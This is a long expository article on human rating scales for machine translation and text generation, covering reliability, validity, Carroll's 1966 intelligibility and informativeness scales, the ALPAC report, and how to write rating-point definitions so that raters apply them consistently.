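# Human rating scales for machine output: reliability, validity and reuse across tasks

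## What a rating scale does, and what reliability and validity mean

A rating scale is an ordered set of scores, usually with a description of each, that people assign to a piece of work, as teachers do when they mark essays. Researchers who build systems for translation, summarisation or speech use rating scales because a good text can be worded in many ways, and a word-by-word comparison with one reference answer misses most of them. Raters may be experts, students or paid workers on an online platform. How far their scores can be trusted depends on reliability and validity. Reliability is how far scores stay the same when the rater, the occasion or the sample of output changes. Validity is how far the evidence supports interpreting the scores as a measure of the intended quality.

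### Choosing a number from 1 to 9

Carroll (1966), in *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, asked Harvard students to rate English sentences from 1 to 9. People and machines had translated the sentences from a Russian book on cybernetics. A 9 meant that a sentence read like ordinary text, and a 1 meant that no amount of study would make it clear. One machine translation, shown alone on a page, was "However far not each machine is called an automatic device." The hard choice is between a 6 and a 7. A 7 is for a sentence that is generally clear but has somewhat poorer style or word order than an 8. A 6 is for a sentence whose general idea is clear almost at once, although bad style and grammar interfere with full comprehension. Three students gave the machine's sentence an average of 7.00.

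The criterion is the quality being rated, in this case intelligibility. The wording beside each number is the scale-point definition, sometimes called an item definition or a descriptor. Without these definitions, two students who found an output equally intelligible might rate it 7 and 5.

A rating scale measures one criterion, so a text can score well on one scale and badly on another. A published human translation of the same Russian sentence ran "However, each machine is far from being called an automaton." The students found it easier to read than the machine's version and gave it 8.33. But the Russian means that by no means every machine may be called an automaton, and the human translator made it a claim about all machines. Carroll had a separate scale for such cases, called informativeness. Raters state how much the original adds to what they learned from the translation, so a high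 score means a poor translation. The fluent human sentence got 5.67 and the clumsy machine sentence 2.33.

The same Russian sentence also shows why reliability matters. Another human translator, working fast, had written "However, far from each machine is called an automatic machine." Three students who knew no Russian gave this version 7.33 for intelligibility, while three readers of Russian gave it 4.00. Carroll had told the second group to use their Russian to make sense of the English. This should have raised their scores, and across the whole experiment it seems to have done so slightly. With only three people in each group, the scores depend heavily on who happens to be rating.

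Raters can also disagree with themselves, giving the same sentence a different score a month later, and researchers seldom check for this. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, cite a count of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research, of which 56 reported whether raters gave the same answer twice. They define reliability as whether a measurement can be repeated and validity as whether it is correct.

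Transfer means using a scale on a task, type of output or group of raters other than the one researchers tested it on. If raters use Carroll's nine-point scale to judge summaries of news articles, the numbers and wording stay the same, but the evidence that the scale works came from translated sentences about cybernetics. Researchers still have to show that it works for summaries.

### Agreement without validity, and noise that averages out

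Raters can agree with one another and still give wrong scores. Suppose researchers are measuring how intelligible four translated sentences are, and that they already know the true scores, which they never would in practice. Two panels of three raters score the sentences from 1 to 9.

| Sentence | True intelligibility | Length in words | Steady panel | Mean | Noisy panel | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
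| A | 8 | 9 | 3, 3, 2 | 2.7 | 9, 6, 9 | 8.0 |
| B | 6 | 14 | 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4, 8, 6 | 6.0 |
| C | 4 | 22 | 6, 6, 7 | 6.3 | 5, 4, 2 | 3.7 |
| D | 2 | 31 | 8, 8, 8 | 8.0 | 2, 1, 4 | 2.3 |

The three raters on the steady panel never differ by more than a point, but they all rank the sentences in exactly the reverse of the correct order because they have unintentionally started rewarding length. The raters on the noisy panel differ by three or four points on every sentence, and each gets the order wrong: one puts C above B, another puts B above A, and the third puts D above C. Yet their average scores rank the four sentences correctly and are close to the true values.

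A simple model explains both results. Each score is *T* + *B* + *E*, where *T* is the true quality of the sentence, *B* is an error that the whole panel shares on that sentence, and *E* is an error specific to one rater. Averaging over *k* raters leaves *T* and *B* unchanged and, if the individual errors are independent, divides the variance of *E* by *k*. Adding raters therefore reduces only the individual error. Comparing the raters with each other does not reveal *B* either, because *B* shifts all their scores in the same direction. To find it, a researcher needs evidence from outside the panel, such as ratings from a different kind of rater or a test of whether people understood the sentence.

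The noisy panel did well partly by luck, because its errors fell on both sides of the truth. If the four sentences had been closer in quality, three such raters would often have got the order wrong.

Length affects real judgements. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) cites earlier research in which people perceived longer summaries as better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined answers to clinical cases and found that the preferred answers were systematically longer than the rejected ones, while preferences conflicted with the safety scores. Whether a preference for length is a mistake depends on the criterion, and its effect can be very hard to isolate. In the human comparisons that *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes, the text designed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of cases, so a rater who always picked the longer text would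 have scored almost perfectly. The actual raters picked the better text 66.9% of the time. The researchers then brought 12 raters back for 300 further judgements with the lengths reversed. This still did not separate a bias towards length from a sound judgement of quality, because a longer text may contain more useful analysis and because rewriting a text to a new length changes more than its length. Carroll knowingly let length affect his intelligibility ratings, reasoning that a translation's length relative to the original is part of its adequacy.

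SummEval provides a real counterpart to the steady panel. It is a public collection of 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared the two groups. The crowdworkers agreed with each other quite well. Any one crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of *k* raters as *kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*), where *R* is the reliability of one rater. For coherence, one crowdworker's reliability of 0.49 becomes 0.83 for the mean of five, a figure most researchers would accept.

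But the system that wrote a summary accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's scores, which is what chance alone would produce, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts' scores. The crowd's scores varied with the source article instead. The two groups' average scores, for the same summaries on the same four criteria, had correlations between 0.01 and 0.07. Length did not explain this, since the crowd's scores hardly varied with it.

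The case shows that two panels can both pass a reliability check while measuring different things, so at least one of them was not measuring what the scale's labels describe. It does not prove that the experts were right. They rated in two rounds and could see each other's earlier scores in the second, which may have made their scores more similar, and the cause of the panels' disagreement remains unknown.

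### Human ratings as the standard for machines

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a regular contest between translation systems and ranks them by human ratings. In 2025 the organisers first published a provisional ranking from automatic scores. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that it might favour systems that generate several translations and keep the one an automatic scorer scores highest. They said the human ranking would replace it because it was more reliable. For the following year, WMT (2026) dropped the provisional ranking and stopped using automatic scores to weed out weak entrants. That year's human evaluation comprised 102,060 rated items covering 48 systems (*In the Blind*, 2026). Only about a fifth of the pairings of a text segment with a system were rated more than once, so the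 ranking depends more on averaging out noise over many segments than over many raters.

The choice of rating method can change which system ranks first. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared translation systems under several rating protocols and got inconsistent rankings. It attributes the inconsistency to combining many qualities into one number, so that each method favours some of them.

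Human ratings are also used to check automatic scorers, and this use has grown quickly. Most developers cannot pay people to read every output of every version of a system, so they use automatic metrics, which are programs that calculate a score. Increasingly, they also use a language model as a judge, which reads the text and the scoring instructions and returns a rating as a human rater would. Researchers usually check these automatic scores by comparing them with human ones. At WMT (2026), a separate contest ranks automatic scorers by how closely their scores correlate with people's scores from 0 to 100. The planned baselines included BLEU, an old metric that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, and general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Terra. An error in the human scores therefore affects every automatic scorer that researchers select or tune to match them.

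*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on automatic text generation from 2020 to 2025. Language models served as judges in under 1% of the papers before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Only 254 of the 679 papers that used a model as judge checked it against human raters. In those that did, the model agreed moderately well with people on overall quality, but the typical correlation for fluency and coherence was around 0.4 or lower. Papers with a model as judge were somewhat more likely than others to include human ratings too, so the decline in human evaluation does not by itself show that models are replacing human raters.

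Papers often give few details about their human ratings. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 recent papers in which people rated longer machine-written texts. About half included the instructions given to raters, and about half justified their choice of criteria. Among the papers with more than one rater, 51% reported how well the raters agreed. Papers that used human ratings to test a model as a judge were no better documented than the rest, although their conclusions depend even more on those ratings.

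Poor reliability in the human scores weakens any check against them. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) discusses a statistical test of whether a model could replace one member of a rating panel, and cites a warning that the test becomes unreliable when the human raters agree poorly. If the remaining raters disagree, there is little consistent judgment for the model to match.

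Poor validity is harder to spot, and the SummEval summaries show how much it can matter. Narayanan had one language model score all 1,600 of them and compared its ratings with each human panel. Its correlation averaged 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers, so whether the model seemed a fair judge depended on which panel a researcher used. Across six versions of the model, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.05. The three experts predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the model did. These results come from one collection of summaries and one family of models. Nobody knows how common such splits are, because few public collections keep the scores of two separate panels on the same texts.

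### One family of scales

Carroll wrote his scales of intelligibility and informativeness for typed sentences. In 2009 Elisabet Tiselius applied them to the work of conference interpreters, who translate speech aloud. In 2021 Claudio Fantinuoli and Bianca Prandi used scales from the same family to compare interpreters with machine interpreting, the automatic translation of speech as the speaker talks.

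A scale that works for one task may not work for another. On Carroll's scale, a 5 describes a sentence whose general idea is intelligible "only after considerable study". A person listening to a live interpreter cannot stop to study a sentence, so it is unclear what a 5 would mean to that listener, or whether a rater working from a transcript would be judging the same thing.

When people are compared with machines, a scale that works for human output may not treat machine output fairly. Carroll had human and machine translations scored together, but in 1966 the human translations averaged near the top of the intelligibility scale and the machine translations near the middle. Several of his definitions also mention typical faults of the programs of that time, such as untranslated words and alternative expressions left side by side. Current systems rarely produce these faults, and *Refined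 Assessment for Translation Evaluation* reports machine translations scoring above human reference translations on accuracy. A scale that favoured one side by half a point would still have put the human translators first in 1966, but it could decide the result between an interpreter and a machine of nearly equal quality.

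## Building a scale: intelligibility and informativeness in 1966

John B. Carroll, a psychologist at Harvard, built his scales because the American government wanted to know whether machine translation was worth paying for. The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency had funded research on it for about a decade. In 1964 they had the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), and Carroll was a member. The committee wrote in *Language and Machines* (1966) that the government had no reliable way to measure the quality of a translation, and Carroll's experiment was the committee's attempt to find one.

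### What earlier methods lacked

In *Some Psychological Methods for Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, Miller and Beebe-Center (1956) asked bilingual judges to score short translations from French and German between 0 and 100. A 0 meant the translation was no better than none and a 100 meant it was the best imaginable, but the scores in between had no descriptions. The judges complained bitterly and disagreed so much that even obvious differences in quality were barely significant. A second group scored the translations without seeing the originals. Their scores correlated closely with the first group's, which suggests that the first judges were rating grammar more than faithfulness.

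Pfafflin (1965), in *Evaluation of Machine Translations by Reading Comprehension Tests and Subjective Judgments*, gave raters the easier task of deciding whether a sentence was clear, unclear or meaningless. They ranked the machine-translated sentences very consistently but called most of the human-translated sentences clear, so the method could hardly tell one human translation from another. Pfafflin also tested how well people could answer questions about what they had read. Carroll objected that every text needed new questions, so the standard would shift with the difficulty of the questions.

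He also ruled out measuring quality by counting something in the text, such as words. If such a count worked, he argued, the builders of translation systems could use it to produce their translations, and the evaluation would become circular. In 2025 the WMT organisers warned of much the same problem with systems that keep whichever translation an automatic metric scores highest.

### Sorting sentences into nine piles

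Carroll decided that an adequate translation needs intelligibility and fidelity. An intelligible translation reads like normal, well-edited prose and is easy to understand for someone who knows the subject. A translation with high fidelity distorts or contradicts the original as little as possible. A translation can be fluent but wrong, as the human sentence about automata was, and one that is hard to understand may be accurate if the original is also hard to understand.

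To build the intelligibility scale, Carroll took about 200 translated sentences from a passage he did not use in the main experiment. He sorted and re-sorted them into nine piles until the sentences in each pile seemed equally intelligible and the steps between neighboring piles seemed equally large. He let the piles differ in size, and more sentences ended up at the intelligible end. He then read each pile and wrote a description of it, which he revised after discussing the wording in one of his seminars.

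This is the method of equal-appearing intervals, which psychologists had already used for weights, handwriting and opinions. Equal steps matter because researchers average the scores. Suppose raters give half the sentences in one translation a 9 and the other half a 5, and every sentence in another translation a 7. Both average 7, but it makes sense to call them equally good only if the step from 5 to 7 is as large as the step from 7 to 9.

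Carroll only partly followed the method's rule against describing every pile. In *The Measurement of Attitude*, Thurstone and Chave had 300 people sort 130 statements about the church into eleven piles, from the most to the least appreciative, and labelled only the two end piles and the neutral one. They argued that describing every pile would have set the distances between piles, and the steps might no longer have looked equal to the people sorting. Carroll wrote his descriptions after sorting, so they could not influence it. But his raters worked from the descriptions, so they used equal steps only as far as the wording conveyed them. He also sorted alone, so the spacing depends on one person's judgement.

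Even with many sorters the method has weaknesses. Thurstone, in *Fechner's Law and the Method of Equal-Appearing Intervals*, asked 101 people to sort cards bearing 68 to 198 dots into ten piles. The cards with the fewest dots went into the first pile in 246 of 404 sortings, and he thought people would have used piles beyond the two ends if allowed. He also suspected that the results depend on which items people sort, because they tend to even out the size of their piles. Hevner, in *An Empirical Study of Three Psychophysical Methods*, had 370 people judge handwriting samples in three ways. Ranking the samples and choosing between pairs of them gave practically the same scale, while sorting them into piles gave quite different spacing.

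Carroll's evidence for equal steps was that average reading times rose in almost a straight line as average intelligibility fell. But he had only six translations, and the students gave none of them an average rating below 4.7, so this is weak evidence that the steps at the bottom of the scale are equal.

Carroll chose nine points because he wanted finer distinctions than some earlier scales made with three or five. Finer distinctions could help with results like Pfafflin's, where most human translations fell into the one "clear" category. The top three points of Carroll's scale are all for generally clear sentences. An 8, for example, is for a sentence with small slips that a reader could easily correct. The low points also separate bad sentences from one another. A 4 looks intelligible, but the reader can grasp the idea only vaguely. A 3 reads like nonsense, although a reader who studies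 it at length can guess the meaning. A 2 is almost impossible to understand even after study, but does not seem completely nonsensical.

### Reading the informativeness scale

Carroll measured fidelity indirectly. The rater first studies the translated sentence and takes whatever meaning he can from it. He then reads the original, or a trusted translation of it, and scores how much it adds to or changes what he had understood. A high score therefore counts against the translation, which makes the results easy to misread.

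| Score | What the rater gets from the original |
|---|---|
| 9 | It makes all the difference, or reverses the meaning |
| 8 | It changes his impression greatly, without reversing the meaning |
| 6 | It puts him on the right track about the structure and individual words |
| 4 | It adds some information about structure, and perhaps corrects small misunderstandings |
| 3 | It corrects one or two words, which slightly changes the meaning |
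| 2 | It adds no new meaning, but he is more confident that he understood |
| 1 | It adds neither meaning nor confidence |
| 0 | It contains less information than the translation, if anything |

Carroll described 5 and 7 only as lying between their neighbours.

Suppose the original sentence is "Do not start the pump until the valve is open." The translation "Do not start the pump before the opening of the valve" is a little stiff, but the original adds nothing to it, so it gets a 1 for informativeness. The translation "Do not start the pump until the valve is closed" is perfect English but reverses the instruction, so it gets a 9, the worst score. "Pump not start until valve the opened" is far worse English, but a reader who has worked out the meaning might need the original only for reassurance, so it gets a 2.

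Carroll built this scale the same way as the first, by sorting the same sentences into piles, but this time he paired each one with a careful English version of the original. He needed a tenth pile for translations that added information not in the Russian sentence, presumably from the rest of the passage. For example, a translator who knows the context may supply the gender of a pronoun that the Russian leaves open. The tenth pile became the scale's zero point.

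The zero point causes two difficulties. In his article, Carroll reserved it for translations that "justifiably" supply information, and he regarded unjustified additions as a failure of fidelity, but the definition he gave raters omits that word. It describes a translator who has added meaning, apparently to make the passage easier to understand. A rater looking at one isolated sentence cannot check whether the addition is right, so an invented detail could also get a 0. The second difficulty is that low scores are good, so when scores are averaged, a sentence with an invented detail that got a 0 would improve the average more than a sentence that matched the original exactly and got a 1.

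A perfect sentence scores 9 for intelligibility and 1 for informativeness, and Carroll expected the two scores to add up to about 10 in most cases. He advised researchers to check how far the sum of a translator's average scores is from 10. A total well above 10 suggests a translation that reads well but misleads, like the fluent human-translated sentence about automata, whose two scores came to 14. If the total is well below 10, the translation may be clumsy but still convey the meaning, or the original may be obscure.

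### Style at the top, syntax at the bottom

Carroll admitted that his intelligibility scale might measure more than one thing. The difference between neighbouring points depends mostly on style and word choice near the top of the scale, and on how the words of the sentence fit together near the bottom. Moving from 8 to 9 therefore means that a sentence is more polished, while moving from 3 to 4 means that a reader can make out an idea that was almost lost before.

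His defence was that the translations did seem to fall along a single line, and that raters could place them on it reliably. Thurstone and Chave had defended attitude scales in a similar way. They pointed out that people call one man better educated than another even though the two may have learned quite different things, and that the comparison still conveys something useful.

Carroll's argument from reliability is weaker than his argument that translations fall along one line, because raters can agree on a mixture of qualities without anyone knowing what the mixture is. The second argument depends on the translations he had. Bad syntax and bad word choice occurred together in the machine output of the time, so one ordering captured both. A grammatical, elegant sentence whose technical terms make no sense together has no obvious place on the scale, because its style belongs at 8 or 9 but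 a reader may understand it no better than one rated 3.

### The experiment

Carroll used the Russian book *Mashina i Mysl'* (*Machine and Thought*), published in 1960, for the test. Of the six English translations, three were by people: a published one, supposedly done with care, and two done quickly. Three different computer programs produced the rest. Carroll had planned to use the published translation as the standard of comparison, but it turned out to contain many small faults and some misleading passages. Two specialists from Harvard's Slavic department therefore made a new translation, which replaced the Russian text for raters who could not read Russian.

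He drew 36 sentences at random from each of four passages, on subjects such as logic and the origin of cybernetics, for a total of 144 sentences, each in six translations. He left out sentences with formulas or tables. He also dropped any sentence that one of the translators had carelessly skipped or left incomplete, because he thought managers could deal with carelessness in other ways. The scores therefore do not reflect these omissions.

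Each rater judged all 144 sentences in a mix of the six translations, but saw only one version of each sentence, because reading one version would have made the next easier to understand. Three raters in each group scored every translated sentence. The sentences appeared one to a page in random order, so raters could not use the context. Carroll reasoned that each translated sentence should convey at least the core of its meaning on its own, and he expected any slight unfairness from this rule to balance out.

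The first group of raters was 18 male third-year Harvard students who were studying science or mathematics, had scored high on a test of verbal ability, and knew no Russian. The second group was 18 men who read Russian expertly, most of them graduate students or teachers of the language. Everyone had a one-hour practice session with 30 sentences. They then did three sessions of about 90 minutes, at least a day apart, in which they rated 48 sentences for intelligibility and then the same 48 for informativeness. Carroll told them that machines had made some of the translations, but not which ones.

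Carroll deliberately mixed good and bad translations because he believed that raters who see the whole range of quality are less likely to shift their standards. But the mixture also affects the scores, as Pfafflin had found. Her raters called 77% of human-translated sentences clear when they saw only those, and 91% when machine translations were mixed in. For machine-translated sentences, the share fell from 49% to 39%. A score on Carroll's scale therefore depends partly on which other sentences the raters saw. To address this, he proposed creating a permanent collection of comparison sentences, spread evenly from good to bad, and scattering the sentences of any new translation among them. He left open how many comparison sentences this would take.

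### What the ratings showed

The students without Russian gave these average scores for intelligibility:

| Translation | Average |
|---|---|
| Published human translation | 8.30 |
| Rapid human translation, first translator | 8.21 |
| Rapid human translation, second translator | 7.36 |
| Machine program B | 5.72 |
| Machine program A | 5.50 |
| Machine program C | 4.73 |

All three human translations scored better than all three machine translations on both scales and with both groups of raters, and the gaps were unlikely to be due to chance. The ratings also identified the weakest human translation and the weakest machine translation. They did not separate the published translation from the better of the rapid ones, or the two best programs from each other.

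The scores of human and machine translations overlapped much more for single sentences than for the averages. Some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human-translated ones, and the quality of machine output varied much more from sentence to sentence. Carroll concluded that researchers need a fairly large sample of sentences and at least three or four raters.

The informativeness ratings put the translations in almost exactly the reverse order of the intelligibility ratings. Carroll suggested that for practical purposes it might be enough to collect intelligibility ratings from raters with high verbal ability, but he recommended keeping the informativeness scale as a safeguard against translators who write well and get the meaning wrong. The safeguard matters more than the near-perfect correlation suggests, because with only six translations, three good and three poor, almost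 any two measures of quality would have correlated strongly.

In both groups, the raters agreed better on intelligibility than on informativeness, where the variance between their scores was roughly twice as large. One likely reason is that scoring informativeness takes more steps, since the rater has to remember what he understood before he saw the original and then judge how much that understanding has changed.

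The students also agreed with one another better than the readers of Russian did, on both scales. Carroll presented this as an advantage of raters who do not know the original language, and added that they are more like the people who use translations. But he had selected the students, and not the readers of Russian, for verbal ability and knowledge of science. The readers of Russian also used their Russian to interpret the English, and for informativeness they compared English with Russian, while the students compared English with English. The experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered. No one rated the new Harvard translation against the Russian either, so if it contained errors, the students would have marked down correct translations.

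Carroll also calculated how precise a smaller study would be. If a researcher picked 36 sentences at random from a translation, mixed them with others of varied quality, and had 18 raters each score six of the 36, every sentence would get three ratings, and the average intelligibility score would have a standard error of about .17. The standard error is the typical distance between such an average and the one that unlimited sentences and raters would give. This error is small compared with the 1.64-point gap between the worst human translation and the best machine translation, and Carroll expected the method to distinguish human from machine translations for a long time. But it is about twice the 0.09-point gap between the two best human translations, so a study of this size could not have ranked them.

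### How ALPAC used the work

The committee put Carroll's stopwatch to more direct use than his scales. His raters had timed themselves, and they took about twice as long to read and rate a machine-translated sentence as a human-translated one. ALPAC used this to calculate when unedited machine translation would save money:

*S* = *C*<sub>H</sub> − *C*<sub>M</sub> − *WN*(*T*<sub>M</sub> − *T*<sub>H</sub>)

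Here *S* is the saving per 1,000 words, *C*<sub>H</sub> and *C*<sub>M</sub> are the costs of human and machine translation, *W* is the hourly cost of a reader's time, *N* is the number of readers, and *T*<sub>M</sub> and *T*<sub>H</sub> are the hours each reader needs for the machine and human versions. The committee put the cost at $21.60 for human translation and $7.63 for machine translation, a reader's time at $10 an hour, and the reading time at 0.16 hours for the machine version and 0.08 for the human one. Machine translation therefore saved $13.97 before reading time was counted, and each reader reduced that saving by 80 cents, so it saved money only with 17 or fewer readers. One agency sent out 175 copies of about 90% of its translations.

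The doubled reading time was probably too pessimistic, because Carroll's raters read isolated sentences and also had to choose a score. ALPAC itself cited a test in which people read unedited machine translations of Russian documents 21% more slowly, and Pfafflin's readers took about 24% longer over a passage. If reading takes 21% longer, the same formula breaks even at about 83 readers, which would still rule out machine translation for documents with 175 readers. The formula also leaves out comprehension, which was worse for the machine translations in the test ALPAC cited.

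The committee concluded that useful machine translation was not in prospect. In *ALPAC*, a history of the report, Hutchins (1996) calls Carroll's results the principal basis for that conclusion. This seems too strong. The committee first argued that projects had needed people to correct the machine's output, and then cited Carroll's experiment to support its remark that uncorrected output made "slow and painful reading". Hutchins also says, more convincingly, that the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation research for some twenty years, although a few projects continued and others had already closed. The committee still put practical methods for evaluating translations first on its list of translation research to support. According to Hutchins, Carroll's study greatly influenced many of the evaluations that followed.

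## Defining criteria and scale points so that raters read them alike

Two raters who think the same of a text can still give it different scores if they understand the scale differently. Carroll guarded against this by discussing his definitions in a seminar and giving every rater an hour of practice. Many later studies have taken less care. *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* (Ruan, Wang and Wan, 2024) collected 227 sets of rating instructions from conference papers on text generation published between 2020 and 2022. Four trained students found at least one defect in 77% of them. The most common defects were a vague description of the task and a scale whose criteria or points had no definition. The 77% figure does not measure how much raters disagreed as a result, and only about 30% of the papers with human evaluation had released their instructions.

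### Two qualities in one scale point

In *MiraMind* (2025), two psychiatrists compared machine-written statements of the main results of medical reviews with the reviews' abstracts and scored each statement from 0 to 2. They gave a 2 to accurate and complete statements, a 1 to those that were partially correct, incomplete or slightly inaccurate, and a 0 to those that were missing, unsupported or substantially incorrect.

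Suppose the abstract reports that a drug cut relapses by a third and that more patients stopped taking it because of side effects. One statement gives only the result on relapses. Another gives both results but says relapses fell by 30%. Both statements get a 1, so the scores don't show whether the system leaves things out or gets them wrong.

Raters start to disagree when a scale point joins two qualities with "and". If a 5 is for text that is "accurate and easy to read" and a 1 is for text that is "inaccurate and hard to read", a text that is accurate but hard to read fits neither. A rater who cares most about accuracy might give it a 4, and one who cares most about readability might give it a 2. Ruan and colleagues reprint a real case in which crowdworkers had to choose the "more descriptive and/or figurative" of two image captions. For a photograph of a beach at dusk, "Two overturned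 boats on grey sand" is more descriptive and "The sea has gone home for the night" is more figurative, so a rater could defend either choice.

Scoring the qualities separately fixes this. For the medical statements, one scale would be "Accuracy: does the abstract contradict anything in the statement?" and another "Completeness: does the statement report every main result?" The statement without the side effects then loses points only for completeness, and the one with the wrong percentage only for accuracy. The MiraMind researchers recovered part of this distinction by having the psychiatrists record the smallest edit that would correct each statement, which would be an addition for the incomplete statement and a modification for the inaccurate one.

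Rating each criterion on a separate scale takes longer, and a researcher who wants one overall result must decide how to combine the scores. On a single scale that mixes criteria, each rater decides how to weigh them, and the researcher can't see how.

### "Somewhat" and "generally"

On Carroll's scale, an 8 is for a sentence whose faults a reader could easily correct, and a 7 is for one that is "generally clear and intelligible" but "somewhat poorer" in style or word order. One rater might give an 8 to "The committee has postponed until next month the taking of a decision about the budget" because the clumsy phrasing is easy to correct. Another might find the style somewhat poorer than that and give it a 7. Both understood the sentence equally well and noticed the same fault, but the scale doesn't define how much poorer "somewhat poorer" is, so each had to decide.

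A better definition replaces the vague degree with something that a rater can check:

- 8: You could correct the sentence by changing or deleting one or two words.
- 7: You understood the sentence at first reading, but to correct it you would have to rearrange it.

The sentence about the committee is now a 7, because the natural version is "The committee has postponed its decision about the budget until next month." Carroll used a similar check lower on his scale, where a 6 and a 5 differ in how long a reader needs to grasp the general idea. Raters can notice how long they took, but the phrase "considerable study" in the definition of a 5 still leaves some room for interpretation.

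The same problem affects judgements of length. *Autorubric* (2026) compares the original labels of 50 test items with a second, independent set. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Response length had the lowest kappa, .51, and the study links this to the boundary between "just right" and "too brief". If someone asks how to get from the station to the museum, raters could give "Take bus 12" either label. A clearer rule would call an answer too brief if the person would have to ask another question before acting on it. Under that rule, "Take bus 12" is too brief because the traveller does not know where to get off.

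### Items that fit two scale points

Suppose a rater using Carroll's intelligibility scale reads "The operator must check the *zadvizhka* before every shift." The grammar is perfect, but the Russian word for "gate valve" is untranslated. Carroll mentions untranslated words in his definitions of 6 and 5, and critical untranslated words in his definition of 4. The general idea is clear at once, which suggests a 6, but the untranslated word names what the operator has to check, which suggests a 4.

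Carroll gave no rule for scoring a sentence that fits two scale points, such as one with a word that readers need in order to act but cannot understand. The simplest fix is "If a sentence fits two points, give the lower one." A more specific rule is "If readers cannot understand a word that they need in order to act, give no more than a 4." Either rule would make raters agree on such a sentence, but the choice also affects the results, because always giving the lower score penalises a system whose sentences combine good grammar with an occasional serious fault.

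Comparisons need a similar rule for ties. Ruan and colleagues give an example of instructions for ranking four summaries that did not cover summaries of equal quality, and suggest telling raters to place these side by side. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that had to use a checklist to choose the better of two answers about hydration. Both answers met every requirement, and the model picked a winner by adding its own criterion, how well each answer fitted healthy drinking habits. Human raters without a rule for ties would also have to invent a criterion, and they might not all invent the same one.

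### Criterion names without definitions

Raters can interpret the instruction "Rate the coherence of this summary from 1 to 5" differently. Suppose the summary is "The mayor resigned on Monday. The bridge will reopen in June. Bus fares fell last year." A rater who thinks coherence means that each sentence makes sense will give it a 5, while one who thinks it means that the sentences connect will give it a 1. A clearer instruction is "Coherence: how well the sentences connect with one another. Ignore whether the facts are correct."

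A criterion's name can also have different established meanings in different fields. In American evaluations of machine translation in the 1990s, raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 according to how much a sentence read like good English. *CLIN* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026), a study of creativity in short Persian literary texts, took its definition of fluency from a psychological test of creative thinking, where fluency means the number of different ideas. The sentence "Snow fell all night" would get a 5 for fluency in the translation evaluations, but a 1 on the Persian study's three-point scale because it contains a single simple idea.

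### Whether an omission counts

Suppose a source text says "The museum is open every day except Monday, and entry is free on Sundays." A system summarises it as "The museum is open every day except Monday." On a 1 to 5 accuracy scale, one rater gives the summary a 5 because everything in it is true, while another gives it a 3 because it leaves out the free entry. *Autorubric* reports a kappa of .62 for factual accuracy, and the two sets of labels typically disagreed because one treated an omission as a factual gap and the other did not.

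Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, evaluated systems that turn structured data, such as weather records, into text. They defined errors in advance to exclude omissions, and had two language models measure separately how much of the data each text covered. Without that coverage measure, a system could have scored well by writing very little.

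A rule that omissions never count still needs an exception. If the summary were "The museum is open every day", the omission would make it false. A full instruction would be "Do not lower the accuracy score for missing information, unless what remains is untrue without it." Carroll, by contrast, treated omission as a failure of fidelity. But he also thought that translators may sometimes leave out what the context makes clear, and he trusted his raters to allow for this.

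### Three meanings of "informativeness"

Carroll's informativeness describes what the original adds to the translation, so a high score counts against the translation. In the 1990s the word meant something else in the evaluations run by ARPA, the research agency of the American Department of Defense. ARPA ran them to measure the progress of the translation systems it was funding (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, 1994). People read a translated newspaper article and answered multiple-choice questions about it, and a high informativeness score meant that the translation was good. An earlier round had used the plainer name "comprehension" for such a test. The ARPA measure closest to Carroll's informativeness was called adequacy. Raters compared the translation with a professional one, phrase by phrase, and judged how much of the professional version's information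 it contained.

A third meaning appears in research on interpreting. In *Towards the evaluation of automatic simultaneous speech translation from a communicative perspective*, Fantinuoli and Prandi (2021) had six people rate human interpreters and a machine for intelligibility and informativeness, and reported the informativeness results as accuracy. Informativeness here means how much of the speaker's content is preserved, though Fantinuoli and Prandi found it hard to define objective criteria for it. *Exploring the Correlation between Human and Machine Evaluation of Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2024), which follows their method, also uses both names. It defines accuracy as the ability of a translation to convey the meaning of the original, then states that its focus is informativeness.

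The museum sentence shows how far apart the three meanings are. Suppose a translation leaves out the free entry on Sundays.

- On Carroll's scale it gets a higher score than a complete translation would, because the original adds something.
- On a multiple-choice test, a reader would lose nothing if the question were about Mondays, but would get a question about the entry fee wrong.
- As a measure of preserved content, its informativeness is lower than that of a complete translation.

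Combining results from all three kinds of study because they share a name would mean averaging numbers that move in opposite directions.

*Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft et al., 2020) reviewed 165 papers in which people rated machine-generated text. It found more than 200 different terms for the qualities rated, and concluded that the field urgently needed standard terminology.

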